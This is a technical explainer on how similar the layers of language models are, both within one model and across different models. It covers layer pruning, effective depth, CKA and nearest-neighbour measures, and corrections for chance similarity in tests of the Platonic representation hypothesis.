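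However, similarity contributed less to this success than the method suggests. Deleting the deepest layers except the last worked almost as well after healing, though much worse without it. Hinostroza, Toro Icarte and colleagues (2026) found in *Rethinking Layer Relevance in Large Language Models Beyond Cosine Similarity* that deleting a random quarter of the layers was also competitive after healing. When they deleted half, choosing layers by similarity scored 31.2 and choosing at random scored 20.5, on a scale where 0 is chance and 100 is perfect. Similarity therefore helps to choose layers, but the good scores after light pruning may show mainly that fine-tuning can repair the damage.

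### Harder tests of the pruned models

MMLU was also a lenient test. In *When Fewer Layers Break More Chains*, Wang, Lyu and colleagues (2025) pruned Qwen3-8B with ShortGPT, which removes the layers whose input and output have the highest cosine similarity. MMLU accuracy declined slowly, but accuracy on AIME24, a set of 30 competition mathematics problems that can require thousands of tokens of reasoning, was near zero once they had removed 10 percent of the layers.

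They also varied how many tokens the model could use for reasoning. With one layer missing, Qwen3-8B still largely benefited from a higher limit, but with two or three missing it stopped improving. The pruned models often got stuck in loops, repeating the same check or deduction. Fine-tuning on 10,000 reasoning examples helped when two or three layers were missing, but left the model far below its original performance. The test problems are both harder and longer than MMLU questions, so the results don't show whether difficulty or length causes the collapse.

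Hinostroza and colleagues directly tested the link between similarity and importance by removing single layers from Pythia, Mistral and OLMo models and measuring the loss of accuracy on ten datasets. They did not test the first two and last two layers, which are clearly important. The correlation between how much a layer changes the stream and how accuracy changes without it was −0.46 for Pythia, −0.23 for Mistral and −0.15 for OLMo. It would be close to −1 if similarity predicted importance perfectly. OLMo's layer 16 barely changes the stream, yet removing it cut accuracy by an average of 66 percent.

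They also proved that no threshold of change is low enough to guarantee that a layer can be safely removed. For any set of distinct inputs and any small amount of change, they can construct a transformer that answers every input correctly, but gets them all wrong if the layer that changes the stream least is removed. That layer makes a tiny change that later layers amplify. The other layers make large changes in coordinates that don't affect the answer, so the size of their changes overstates their importance.

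A layer's importance also depends on the task. Removing OLMo's layer 14 reduced accuracy by about 41 percent on a mathematics dataset but by about 1 percent on a programming dataset. Hinostroza and colleagues repeated the pruning experiment on Llama-3-8B, choosing layers by their measured effect on each task. HellaSwag accuracy stayed high after they removed several layers, and GSM8K accuracy fell only slightly after they removed two. The earlier conclusion that reasoning needs every layer therefore depended partly on which layers the similarity measure selected. But a model pruned for one task may lose abilities that another task needs.

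Similarity remains attractive because it is fast to compute. Pruning a quarter of Llama-3-8B took about 9 minutes on average with cosine similarity and 4.6 hours with the accuracy test.

### Why running sums look alike

A simple example shows how neighbouring layers can be very similar even if none of them is redundant. Suppose that every layer adds a vector of length 1 to the stream, at right angles to everything added before, and ignore the initial token vector. By Pythagoras, the stream has length √l after l layers. The streams after k and l layers, where k is smaller, have their first k additions in common, so their dot product is k. Their cosine similarity is

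k / (√k · √l) = √(k/l)

The similarity is 0.98 between layers 31 and 32, and 0.5 between layers 8 and 32. Neighbouring layers become more alike with depth, but layer 32 adds as much as layer 1 and repeats nothing.

In this example, the run of n layers with the smallest angular distance is always the deepest one. Gromov and colleagues found a similar pattern in most of their models, except that the last layer was noticeably different. High similarity between deep layers is therefore expected from a running sum, whether or not those layers do anything new.

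Some researchers still treat high similarity between neighbouring layers as a sign of redundancy. *Layer-Informed Fine-Tuning via Three-Stage Functional Segmentation of LLMs* (2026) labels layers "idle" when their similarity to a neighbour exceeds 95 percent, on the grounds that they add little new information. In the example, every neighbouring pair from layers 10 and 11 upwards would exceed that threshold.

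However, the example doesn't show that deep layers matter. Layer 32 turns the stream through a much smaller angle than layer 2 does, and a small turn may well have a small effect, depending on how the rest of the model responds.

### Effective depth

Gahtan, Galil and Bronstein (2026), in *The Residual Stream's Effective Depth*, worked out the equivalent result for CKA. They assume that every layer's additions have the same covariance matrix Σ, which records how the coordinates vary together across inputs, and that different layers' additions are uncorrelated. Only the k shared additions contribute to the covariance between the streams at layers k and l, so it equals kΣ. The streams' own covariances are kΣ and lΣ. This gives

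CKA = ‖kΣ‖² / (‖kΣ‖ · ‖lΣ‖) = k/l

Layers 31 and 32 therefore score 0.97, and layers 8 and 32 score 0.25.

To summarise a whole layer-by-layer similarity matrix in one number, Gahtan and colleagues define the effective depth of a model with L layers as

D = L / (1 + 2 Σ (1 − g/L) ρ(g))

where the sum runs over every gap g from 1 to L − 1, and ρ(g) is the average CKA between layers that are g apart. This is the same as dividing 1 by the average of all the cells in the matrix. If different layers have nothing in common, D equals L. If all the layers are identical up to rotation and scale, D equals 1.

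With scores of k/l, the cells of the matrix add up to L(L + 1)/2. Dividing the number of cells, L², by this total gives

D = 2L / (L + 1)

A model with 4 layers has an effective depth of 1.6, and one with 32 layers has an effective depth of 1.94. The value stays below 2 however many layers the model has, so a low effective depth doesn't mean that a model uses only one or two of its layers.

Gahtan and colleagues compared this reference value with measurements on 16 language models, using the average token vector for each of 10,000 passages. The measurements for 15 of the models fell below the reference value. They also measured versions of some models with random weights.

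| Model | Layers | Reference | Trained | Untrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-2-7B | 32 | 1.94 | 1.15 | 1.16 |
| OLMo-2-13B | 40 | 1.95 | 1.18 | 1.14 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 32 | 1.94 | 1.47 | 1.11 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 32 | 1.94 | 1.09 | 1.50 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 64 | 1.97 | 1.34 | 1.39 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 48 | 1.96 | 2.30 | – |

The untrained models are strong evidence that low effective depth does not mean layers are wasted. Their layers have learned nothing that could be duplicated, yet these models score in the same range as trained ones. Gemma-3-12B was the only model that scored above the reference, and it fell below it when Gahtan and colleagues reduced the influence of extreme activations.

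Most of the gap below the reference appears to come from correlations between the layers' additions. Allowing for the initial token vector and the different sizes of the additions didn't close the gap, but allowing for the measured similarity between additions more than closed it in all 16 models.

The gap alone would be weak evidence of such correlations, because the reference assumes that all layers write in the same directions. If no two layers shared any directions, CKA would be √(k/l) instead of k/l. In the earlier four-input example, a model with one feature and a model with that feature plus a second one score √(1/2), or 0.71, which matches this rule. Even with uncorrelated additions, a 32-layer model of this kind would have an effective depth of about 1.46, almost the same as that of Llama-3.1-8B.

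Measuring the additions directly is more informative. In six models, the average CKA between neighbouring layers' additions ranged from 0.60 to 0.85, so real layers overlap more than the idealised ones. But CKA ignores rotation, so two layers can score as similar even if they write the same distinction between texts in different directions. Later layers might then use that distinction differently.

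Gahtan and colleagues also trained small 12-layer models that shrank the running sum before each addition. Keeping 75 percent of the sum left the effective depth at about 1.1. Keeping only 25 percent raised the effective depth to about 3.2, but those models learned little more than how often each character occurs. These results support the idea that the running sum makes layers similar, and suggest that models may need it to train well.

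Effective depth is also a poor guide to pruning. Gahtan and colleagues measured perplexity, which rises as a model gets worse at predicting text. Skipping the two layers of Llama-3.1-8B that changed the residual stream least raised perplexity from 4.6 to 5.8. Skipping two layers chosen by their effect on effective depth raised it to 662. Similarity between neighbouring layers was a much better guide, but skipping eight layers chosen that way still raised perplexity to 56.1.

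### What happens when a layer is missing

Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025), in *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, examined what each layer adds instead of comparing running sums. Most of their experiments used Llama 3.1 70B and ten GSM8K problems. They first divided the length of each layer's addition by the length of the stream it joined. If all additions had the same length and were at right angles to each other, this ratio would fall smoothly with depth. In the model, it stayed fairly steady through the first half, dropped sharply near the middle and rose again in the last few layers.

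They also measured the cosine similarity between each layer's addition and the stream. A value near zero suggests that the layer writes something new, a negative value that it erases part of the stream, and a positive value that it strengthens what is already there. The values were negative in much of the first half of the model and turned positive near the middle. The similarity between neighbouring layers did not show this change, because it was very high throughout the model.

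To find out what the additions were used for, Csordás and colleagues ran each prompt again with one layer skipped and let the effects pass through the rest of the model. For every later layer, they calculated

‖Δ − Δ′‖ / ‖Δ‖

where Δ is the layer's original addition and Δ′ is its addition in the altered run. They took the largest value across tokens and prompts, since some layers may matter only occasionally.

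Skipping a layer in the first half of the model greatly changed what later layers added. Skipping one in the second half changed this much less, but affected the model's predictions about as much. The late layers therefore seem to make important adjustments to the prediction without building much on one another.

In another version, Csordás and colleagues skipped a layer only for the tokens up to a chosen point and measured the effect on later tokens. Skipping most layers in the second half had almost no effect on those tokens. These layers seem to refine the prediction for the current token instead of producing results that later tokens can use.

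Similarity alone can't establish that a layer is redundant. A layer might closely resemble its neighbour because it does nothing, because it makes a small correction that decides the answer, or because it writes something small that later layers depend on. Researchers can distinguish these cases by skipping the layer. If the layer does nothing, the prediction and the later layers' additions stay the same. If it only corrects the answer, the prediction changes but the later layers' additions don't. If later layers depend on what it writes, their additions change as well.

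Csordás and colleagues argue that models use their depth inefficiently, because half the layers only make fine adjustments. That doesn't mean the layers are redundant in the sense that they can be removed without harm, and the experiments also distinguish these two claims.

Skipping a layer can exaggerate its normal role, because the remaining layers receive inputs unlike those in training. Testing one layer at a time can also miss cases where layers compensate for each other. Hinostroza and colleagues found that removing one layer can make another more or less important. The pattern isn't universal. In Qwen3-32B, the early layers seemed to work mostly independently, and the model began to combine information from earlier tokens only around layer 40.

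### Whether harder problems use more layers

If models used their depth to build on intermediate results, they should rely more on later layers for harder problems. Csordás and colleagues found no sign of this in mathematics problems of increasing difficulty or in questions that required more steps. In *What Affects the Effective Depth of Large Language Models?* (2025), Hu, Zhou and Zhang reached a similar conclusion for Qwen2.5 models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters. Extra training in long-form reasoning didn't make the models use more of their depth either.

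Hu and colleagues also use the term "effective depth", but for the layer at which additions switch from erasing the stream to strengthening it, so their figures can't be compared with those of Gahtan and colleagues. In the 64-layer Qwen2.5-32B, the switch came at layer 43 on HellaSwag. It usually came 55 to 75 percent of the way through a model. With measures based on the logit lens, it mostly came later, often beyond 85 percent, so the share of layers that counts as useful depth depends heavily on the definition.

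In *Do Transformers Use their Depth Adaptively?*, Curth, Lawrence and colleagues (2026) found some evidence that models do use more layers for harder problems. They gave models short stories about family relationships and asked how two people were related. Longer chains of relationships made the problem harder, but the answer was always a single token. Earlier studies had averaged measurements over whole answers, which could hide differences between tokens.

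Curth and colleagues traced the information by changing one relationship in a story so that the model's answer changed. They then replaced one token's vector at one layer with the vector from the original story and checked whether the original answer returned. Repeating this across tokens and layers showed where the model used the information. With longer chains, models generally used more layers to combine information from different tokens. Some of the larger models also reached plausible answers to easy problems several layers earlier than to hard ones. Curth and colleagues call this evidence limited for pretrained models. The evidence was clearer in GPT-2 and Pythia models fine-tuned on the task, especially when the fine-tuning wasn't designed to preserve their general language ability.

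## Layers at matching depths in different language models

Layers within one model can be similar because they share a residual stream. Separately trained models don't share one, so any similarity between their layers must have another source, such as similar training text. Wolfram and Schein (2025), in *Layers at Similar Depths Generate Similar Activations Across LLM Architectures*, compared 24 models and found that the most similar layers are usually at about the same relative depth, even when the models come from different companies and have different numbers of layers.

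### Counting shared neighbours

Their measure, mutual k-nearest neighbours, depends only on which inputs lie close together. For each input, one lists the k other inputs with the most similar vectors in one representation, then does the same in the other representation. The score is the average share of neighbours that appear on both lists:

m = (1/n) Σ |A(x) ∩ B(x)| / k

Here A(x) and B(x) are the two lists for input x, the bars denote the number of inputs on both lists, and the sum is over all n inputs.

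For example, suppose two models represent five texts as vectors with two coordinates. If cosine similarity determines closeness, only the angle of each vector matters. With k = 2, the lists might be:

| Text | Angle in model 1 | Nearest two | Angle in model 2 | Nearest two | Shared |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0° | B, C | 0° | B, C | 2 |
| B | 10° | A, C | 10° | A, C | 2 |
| C | 25° | A, B | 47° | D, E | 0 |
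| D | 60° | C, E | 60° | C, E | 2 |
| E | 80° | C, D | 80° | C, D | 2 |

The models share 8 of 10 neighbours, so the score is 0.8. Text C has moved a long way, but only its own list of neighbours has changed. Rotating all of a model's vectors together would not change the score. Every text counts equally, whereas a few extreme inputs can dominate CKA. But the score doesn't measure how a model arranges texts that aren't close neighbours.

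### Two claims about 24 models

The models have 1 to 70 billion parameters and come from Google, Meta, Mistral, Microsoft and TII, a research institute in Abu Dhabi. All but one are transformers. Wolfram and Schein ran 2,048 web texts, mostly news articles, through each model and recorded the last token's vector after every layer. They then scored every layer of each model against every layer of every other model, using k = 10. Random neighbours would give a score of about 0.005.

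"Layers at Similar Depths Generate Similar Activations Across LLM Architectures" claims that a text's neighbours change from layer to layer within a model, but are similar at corresponding depths in different models. Neither claim is very surprising alone. If neighbours never changed with depth, agreement between models might mean only that some texts are obviously alike. The changes might also be accidents of training if they were different in each model. Together, the claims suggest that models arrange texts in a series of different ways, in roughly the same order.

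One of the texts is a web page about training for ice climbing. Layer 10 of Llama-3.1-8B and layer 20 of Gemma-2-9B share 7 of the page's 10 nearest neighbours. Layer 30 of the Llama model shares none with layer 10 of the same model, but 6 with layer 40 of the Gemma model.

The example also shows that "corresponding" layers can be at different relative depths. Llama-3.1-8B has 32 layers and Gemma-2-9B has 42, so the later pair of layers is 94 and 95 percent of the way up, respectively, but the earlier pair is at 31 and 48 percent. The closest proportional match for Llama's layer 10 is Gemma's layer 13.

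### How the depths line up

In the layer-by-layer similarity matrices, the highest scores form a diagonal band from the first layers of both models to the last. For most pairs of models, layers best match those at about the same fraction of the other model's depth, but the band bends when the models differ greatly in size. The early layers of the 80-layer Llama-3.1-70B match those of the 32-layer Mistral-7B almost one to one. A long run of Llama's middle layers corresponds to a short run of Mistral's, and the late layers all resemble each other.

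Wolfram and Schein suggest that models of any size need about 15 to 20 layers to parse their input, while the middle layers do more optional work that a small model can compress. They didn't test this, but *Semantic Convergence* (2025) offers some support for the one-to-one matches. It compares features that sparse autoencoders found in the 26-layer Gemma-2-2B and the 42-layer Gemma-2-9B. Layer 2 of the smaller model matched layer 2 of the larger especially well, as did layer 6 with layer 6 and layer 22 with layer 39. But the pattern depended on the similarity score, and under RSA and a version of canonical correlation, the middle layers were the most similar.

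Liu, Kangaslahti and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Depth Scaling From Most Layers Being Similar*, give a possible reason why middle layers match at proportional depths. They measured the angle by which each layer turns a token's vector in Pythia models of different depths. The first and last layers turned it by large angles in every model. In the middle layers, the average angle was roughly inversely proportional to the model's number of layers, so it was about half as large in a model with twice as many layers.

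Smaller steps would keep two models matched only if the steps add up, but the changes made by adjacent layers were only weakly correlated. Liu and colleagues think that most middle layers make a similar contribution, each with its own error, and that the errors partly cancel. The common part would then build up in proportion to depth. The changing neighbours would also reflect a gradual drift more than separate stages. This account doesn't explain why models from different companies drift in similar ways.

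### Testing for the diagonal

To check that the diagonal wasn't due to chance, Wolfram and Schein first had to define it for models with different numbers of layers. If the deeper model has n layers and the shallower one m, they count layer i of the deeper model and layer j of the shallower one as on the diagonal when

j ≤ i ≤ j + n − m

For every pair of models, the average score was higher on the diagonal than off it. An ordinary t-test would overstate this evidence because it treats the cells of a matrix as independent, but neighbouring layers have similar representations. Wolfram and Schein therefore built 100,000 scrambled versions of each matrix from randomly chosen blocks of five by five cells. Scrambling in blocks preserves the similarity between neighbouring layers but destroys the large-scale pattern. For the pair of models with the weakest evidence, about 0.5 percent of the scrambled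 matrices had a gap between the two averages at least as large as the real one, or 1.5 percent with blocks of ten by ten.

This test gives good evidence that depth matters for every pair of models, but weaker evidence that layers match at proportional depths, because the diagonal becomes very wide when the models differ in depth. The diagonal covers 26 percent of the cells for Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B, and the two layer pairs in the ice-climbing example lie exactly on its edge. For a 16-layer and an 80-layer model, it covers 81 percent, so the test shows little more than that the early layers of one model don't resemble the late layers of the other. The evidence for proportional matching comes from the positions of the best-matching layers, which this test doesn't assess.

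### What the neighbours have in common

Wolfram and Schein noticed that many of the texts that Llama's layer 10 and Gemma's layer 20 placed near the ice-climbing page end with an invitation to follow someone on Twitter, though the texts otherwise seem to have little to do with the page or with each other. They found no such feature among the neighbours in the later pair of layers, but note that one may exist. They also argue that even if superficial features account for the result, it would still be surprising that separately trained models respond to the same feature at one depth and to something else at another.

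That argument supports the claim about the order of the layers, but it doesn't show that the models represent the texts' meaning in the same way. This is a serious concern with last-token vectors, which may depend heavily on a text's closing words. Early layers in both models might represent two texts similarly because they end with the same token, and late layers might do so because similar endings lead to similar predictions. These changes with depth could produce a diagonal even if the models represented the rest of each text differently. Repeating the comparison with texts cut to end in the same words would test this.

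Wolfram and Schein gave the models 2,048 strings of 100 random characters. Early and late layers mostly grouped the strings by their last few characters, placing those that ended in "Uc" together, for example. These layers agreed strongly between models, but early layers in one model matched late layers in another as well as they matched early ones, so there was no diagonal of high scores at matching depths. The middle layers disagreed between models. A single superficial feature can therefore produce high scores, but here it didn't produce the diagonal that supports the main claim.

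Film reviews produced a diagonal much like the one for news articles. When one model read passages from English books and the other read German translations, agreement was lower and the diagonal was faint. Still, because the passages were in different languages, identical closing words can't explain most of the remaining agreement.

Hu, Niu and Varma (2026), in *Language Models Represent and Transform Concepts with Shared Geometry*, avoided the problem of endings by recording the vector of a chosen word. They placed each of 40 words in 100 Wikipedia passages and used a corrected version of CKA to compare how 23 models arranged the different uses of the same word. Because the word stayed the same, differences between its vectors had to come from the context. The models agreed at matched relative depths, and the agreement collapsed when the researchers scrambled the context. This makes it less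 likely that agreement at matched depths is only a by-product of superficial features, although it doesn't show what produced the neighbours in Wolfram and Schein's study.

### Base and instruction-tuned models

The choice of texts also affected a comparison between Gemma-2-9B and its instruction-tuned version, which Google trained further to follow users' requests. The two versions had similar neighbours at corresponding depths throughout the network on web texts, but their later layers were much less similar on prompts that test instruction following.

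Wolfram and Schein suggest that instruction tuning may target what late layers do, or that Google may have trained only those layers. A comparison using only web texts would not have revealed the change.

### Earlier language models

Wu, Belinkov and colleagues (2020) had already seen signs of proportional matching in *Similarity Analysis of Contextual Word Representation Models*. They used CKA and several other measures to compare how versions of BERT, GPT, GPT-2, XLNet and ELMo, an older recurrent model, represent words from news articles. The 12-layer and 24-layer versions of BERT were most alike at the same relative depth.

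XLNet was an exception, because its lower layers resembled BERT's higher layers. XLNet learns to predict the words of a text in varying orders, and Wu and colleagues suspected that this objective caused the mismatch. In related work, they found that XLNet's lower and middle layers were enough for tasks on which BERT needed its higher layers. They also found that a transformer trained on ELMo's objective was more like ELMo and GPT than like BERT or XLNet. Proportional matching may therefore depend on a shared objective. Comparing Wolfram and Schein's models can't test this, because those models all learned to predict the next token.

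Wu and colleagues found that lower layers were more alike across models than higher ones, whereas Wolfram and Schein found about the same level of agreement at every depth. Wu and colleagues attributed their result to the lower layers being closer to the input, which was the same for every model. Differences in method might also explain why the findings disagree. Wu and colleagues compared individual words, so repeated words may have made the early layers look alike, as may have happened with the Pythia models. The models they studied also had different training objectives, which could have made the upper layers diverge.

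*Five Architectures, One Shared Space Cross-Model Representational Alignment Without Weight Merging* (2026) compares five models by correlating their tables of distances among 160 texts. The average correlation was at least 0.90 before the first layer, where the representations reflected only the tokens. It was lowest a quarter of the way through the layers and rose to about 0.65 at the last layer. Text length and word rarity explained little of the agreement.

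High agreement near the input may be weak evidence of how models process text. Wu and Khosla found that models agreed more on natural sentences than on word lists at every depth, but the gap was smaller in the first layer than in later ones.

### Other measures and architectures

Wolfram and Schein found the diagonal for every value of k they tried, including k = 1, but they didn't repeat the comparison with another kind of measure. They point out that several earlier studies, including Brown and colleagues', used measures that didn't reveal a diagonal. They claim only that models share some properties in this pattern, not that counting neighbours is the correct way to measure similarity. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* (2026) compares words instead of texts. In that study, counting shared neighbours gave the same ranking of agreement between model families as a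 corrected version of CKA, across depths and model sizes.

The diagonal is less clear in *Displacement Geometry Captures Platonic Shared Reality Across Models and Modalities* (Shang, Tang and colleagues, 2026). The researchers rotated one model's vectors to fit another's, then checked whether the direction from one text to another was the same in both. Pairs of language models scored as similar across much of the layer-by-layer matrix, not only along the diagonal. However, they also averaged each text's token vectors and rescaled the representations so that every direction had equal variance. Any of these choices might have weakened the diagonal.

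Layers that match well aren't necessarily interchangeable: when Gorbett and Jana joined two models partway up, the stitches failed.

In *Global Divergence, Local Convergence*, Ben-Artzy and Schwartz (2026) extended the neighbour comparison to Mamba, a state-space model that compresses earlier text into a fixed-size memory instead of using attention. They compared Mamba-1.4B with the transformer Pythia-1.4B on 10,000 tokens, again with k = 10. The two models use the same tokenizer, so each row could stand for a single token. The neighbours in the two models overlapped strongly at corresponding depths, although Mamba has twice as many layers.

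The models' vectors were arranged very differently overall. In the transformers, a single direction dominated the variance, while in Mamba the variance was spread much more evenly. Even after Ben-Artzy and Schwartz corrected for this difference, CKA between the two models was much lower on general text than on sentences expressing one kind of fact, such as people's occupations.

Neighbours also settled early in training. After 5,000 steps, about 4 percent of training, Pythia already resembled Mamba about as closely as it resembled its own final state. The overall spread of its vectors stabilised later, about 25 percent of the way through training.

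## Whether representations converge as models grow

Separately trained language models arrange texts in similar ways at matching depths. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) argues more broadly that models become more alike as they improve, even if one has learned only from text and another only from images. Later work found that some similarity scores rise with model size even when the representations have nothing in common, and researchers now disagree about how much convergence remains after correcting for this.

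### The Platonic Representation Hypothesis

The Platonic representation hypothesis is that neural networks with different objectives and training data "are converging to a shared statistical model of reality". The name refers to Plato's allegory of the cave, in which prisoners know the world only from shadows on a wall. Images and texts correspond to the shadows, and the shared model would describe the world that produced them.

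Huh and colleagues expect representations to converge, partly because fewer representations work well for many tasks than for only a few tasks. They also argue that if one representation is best, larger models are more likely to be able to express it, while smaller models may learn different substitutes.

Models trained on the same data might agree only because they learned the same quirks of that data. As Quanta Magazine's *Distinct AI Models Seem To Converge On How They Encode Reality* (2026) explains, agreement between language and vision models would therefore be stronger evidence of convergence. Huh and colleagues tested for it by giving 1,024 Wikipedia images to vision models and the images' captions to language models, so that corresponding rows of the two representation matrices stood for the same image and caption pair. They counted how many of each pair's 10 nearest neighbours were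 the same in both matrices, a measure called mutual k-nearest neighbours, and reported the score of the best-matching pair of layers.

The better a language model predicted text, the more it agreed with the vision models about which pairs were alike, and the relationship was roughly linear. Language models that agreed more with DINOv2, a vision model, also did better on tests of common sense and mathematics. In a separate comparison of 78 vision models, those that did well on more tasks had representations more similar to each other.

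The highest similarity score between a language model and a vision model was only 0.16 out of 1. Huh and colleagues left open whether the remaining gap was noise or reflected major differences. They also acknowledged that images and text carry different information. For example, it is hard to convey a belief in freedom of speech in an image. Similarity scores rose when the captions were more detailed.

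### Why wider models score higher by chance

Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, showed that comparisons across model sizes can mislead because the score that many measures give by chance depends on width. One can calculate the size of this effect for CKA using random numbers.

Suppose X and Y each have n rows and d columns, and every entry is an independent draw from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. We can skip centring because it makes almost no difference when n is large. The numerator of CKA, ‖YᵀX‖², is the sum of the squares of the d² entries of YᵀX. Each entry is a sum of n independent products with mean 0 and variance 1, so its square averages n, and the numerator averages nd².

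In the denominator, XᵀX has d entries on its diagonal, each the sum of n squared draws. The square of such a sum averages n² + 2n. The squares of the other d(d − 1) entries average n. Adding these up, ‖XᵀX‖² averages

d(n² + 2n) + d(d − 1)n = nd(n + d + 1)

The same holds for Y, so the whole denominator is also about nd(n + d + 1). This gives

CKA ≈ nd² / (nd(n + d + 1)) = d / (n + d + 1)

With 1,024 inputs, the CKA between two unrelated representations is about 0.43 if they have 768 dimensions and about 0.80 if they have 4,096. Even for matrices of pure noise, CKA would rise with width, which could be mistaken for convergence. Lowering the score for unrelated 4,096-dimensional representations to 0.05 would take about 78,000 inputs.

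Random vectors with many dimensions are nearly at right angles to each other, so each input has a large dot product with itself and a small one with every other input. Both models' tables of dot products then have large values on the diagonal and small values elsewhere, so the tables match even if the representations share no signal. The same thing happens when the representations share a weak signal. Gröger and colleagues proved that, in one such case, CKA approaches 1 as width increases and the number of inputs stays fixed, however weak the shared signal is.

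Real representations don't spread evenly over all their dimensions, so their baselines can be much lower. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, give the exact average CKA after randomly shuffling the rows of one representation:

√(P_X · P_Y) / (n − 1), where P = (Σλᵢ)² / Σλᵢ²

Here λᵢ is the variance along the i-th principal direction, and P is the effective number of dimensions. P equals the number of directions if they all have the same variance, and is close to 1 if one direction has nearly all of it. In the example with 4,096 random dimensions, P is about 818, which again gives a baseline of 0.80. But if one direction held 96 percent of the variance, as at a middle layer of Pythia-1.4B, P would be about 1.1 and the baseline about 0.001. The baseline therefore depends on how evenly a model spreads its variance as well as on its width.

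In practice, the similarity score needed to exceed chance still depends on the models' width. When Gröger and colleagues used 1,024 images to compare vision models from the same family that differed only in width, this threshold rose with the models' combined width, with a correlation of 0.88.

Mutual k-nearest neighbours has a much lower baseline. For each input, it compares the two models' lists of the k nearest neighbours among the n − 1 other inputs. If the lists are unrelated, each neighbour on one has a probability of k/(n − 1) of being on the other, so the average score is also k/(n − 1). For k = 10 and 1,024 inputs, this is about 0.01, whatever the models' widths. The score of 0.16 that Huh and colleagues reported is low, but about 16 times the chance level.

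For unrelated data, PWCCA approaches its maximum once the width reaches the number of inputs, while RSA stays near zero.

### Choosing the best of many layer pairs

Depth can also inflate scores, because researchers often compare every layer of one model with every layer of another and report only the highest score. Two 12-layer models have 144 pairs of layers, and two 32-layer models have 1,024. The highest score is likely to rise with the number of pairs, even if all the similarity is accidental.

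Gröger and colleagues derived a limit on this effect. If the chance scores have mean μ and a spread of at most about σ, the expected maximum over M pairs is no more than

μ + Cσ√(log M)

where C is a constant. The limit grows slowly. Going from 144 to 1,024 pairs raises the √(log M) term by only 18 percent, and the real increase is usually smaller because neighbouring layers give similar scores. But deeper models also tend to be wider, so the two effects combine.

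### Correcting scores by shuffling

Gröger and colleagues remove both effects by measuring what the entire procedure would produce by chance:

1. Compute the similarity of every pair of layers and keep the highest score.
2. Shuffle the rows of one model, using the same random order for all its layers. Each caption now has a random image as its partner.
3. Compute the similarity of every pair of layers again and keep the new highest score.
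4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 several hundred times, with a new order each time.
5. Put the real score and the shuffled scores in one list, sort it and take the value 95 percent of the way up as the threshold, τ.
6. Convert the real score s into a calibrated score, (s − τ)/(1 − τ), or zero if this is negative.

Shuffling leaves each model's width, depth and spread of variance unchanged and removes only the link between the two sets of inputs. If the highest CKA is 0.85 and the threshold is 0.80, the calibrated score is 0.25. A perfect score stays at 1. Two unrelated models have at most a 5 percent chance of scoring above zero.

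Step 3 has to repeat the search over layers, because in a simulation with random numbers, correcting each pair of layers separately and then taking the maximum still gave deeper models higher scores.

### The trend after correction

Gröger and colleagues repeated the experiment on captioned images with 12 language models and 17 vision models, which gave 204 pairs. They measured how strongly each similarity score correlated with the language models' ability to predict text.

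| Measure | Correlation before | Correlation after |
|---|---|---|
| Linear CKA | 0.86 | 0.45 |
| Orthogonal Procrustes (48 pairs) | 0.89 | 0.39 |
| Mutual k-nearest neighbours, k = 10 | 0.85 | 0.84 |
| Mutual k-nearest neighbours, k = 100 | 0.79 | 0.79 |

The correction roughly halved the correlations for measures that use all distances or dot products, but barely affected the correlations for measures based on shared neighbours. A comparison of language models with video models showed a similar contrast, although agreement on neighbours rose clearly only with the larger video models.

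Language and vision models still show some overall similarity after the correction, since all 204 pairs scored significantly above chance on CKA as well as on shared neighbours. But the correction removed most of the evidence that overall similarity grows with ability. The remaining correlation of 0.45 isn't negligible, but it is hard to interpret because the 204 pairs involve only 12 language models.

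Gröger and colleagues propose replacing the Platonic hypothesis with an Aristotelian one, in which networks are converging on which inputs are close neighbours. They call this a refinement rather than a refutation because the original hypothesis implies the new one. If two models agreed on every distance between inputs, they would also agree on every neighbour, but they can agree on neighbours without agreeing on distances. Earlier findings of convergence are therefore compatible with the weaker hypothesis.

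The correction also leaves the central 2024 experiment intact, since it relied on shared neighbours. Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026) point out in *Back into Plato's Cave* that Huh and colleagues themselves found only a "weak trend" with CKA. The correction mainly limits what that experiment can establish.

Gröger and colleagues state two limits of their method. No one knows what score true convergence should produce, so calibrated scores can provide evidence for it but can't prove it. Shuffling also assumes that the inputs are interchangeable. If they come in groups, such as several images from one article, the shuffles need to preserve those groups. They also don't explain why models would converge on neighbours but not on overall geometry.

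### Debiased CKA

For CKA, a formula can remove the width effect without any shuffling. Gröger and colleagues credit this debiased version to Murphy and colleagues (2024), and it builds on a statistical estimator from 2012. It drops each input's dot product with itself, which is what makes unrelated tables look alike. Let K and L be the two tables of dot products with their diagonals set to zero, and let kᵢ and lᵢ be the sums of their i-th rows. Then

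H(K, L) = [Σ KᵢⱼLᵢⱼ + (Σkᵢ)(Σlᵢ)/((n − 1)(n − 2)) − 2Σkᵢlᵢ/(n − 2)] / (n(n − 3))

debiased CKA = H(K, L) / √(H(K, K) · H(L, L))

The first term in H compares the tables cell by cell. The other two replace centring, which would bring the diagonal back in. Shi and colleagues prove that the average score over all shuffles is exactly zero, so individual scores can be slightly negative. With 1,024 inputs, the standard deviation of the shuffled scores is about 0.0014.

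Brown and colleagues used a correction of this kind for the Pythia models, so the width effect doesn't explain the similarities they found.

In simulations, Gröger and colleagues' calibrated CKA closely matched debiased CKA. Calibrating by shuffling also works for measures that have no debiasing formula, and it corrects for the search over layers, but that search should matter little for debiased CKA because its chance scores are so close to zero.

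This makes one of Gröger and colleagues' results puzzling. Before shuffling, debiased CKA still correlated at 0.65 with language ability, even though width no longer inflated it. After shuffling, the correlation was −0.01. In a similar test, Shi and colleagues found that shuffling changed the trend in debiased CKA by 0.06 or less. The two studies used different sets of models and calculated the trends differently, which may explain part of the difference in their results.

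### Whether the correction removes too much

Shi and colleagues argue that the CKA trend can disappear because the correction is applied to the maximum score over layers. Chance baselines differ between layers, and the highest baseline tends to set the threshold, even though it may belong to layers that didn't produce the best real score.

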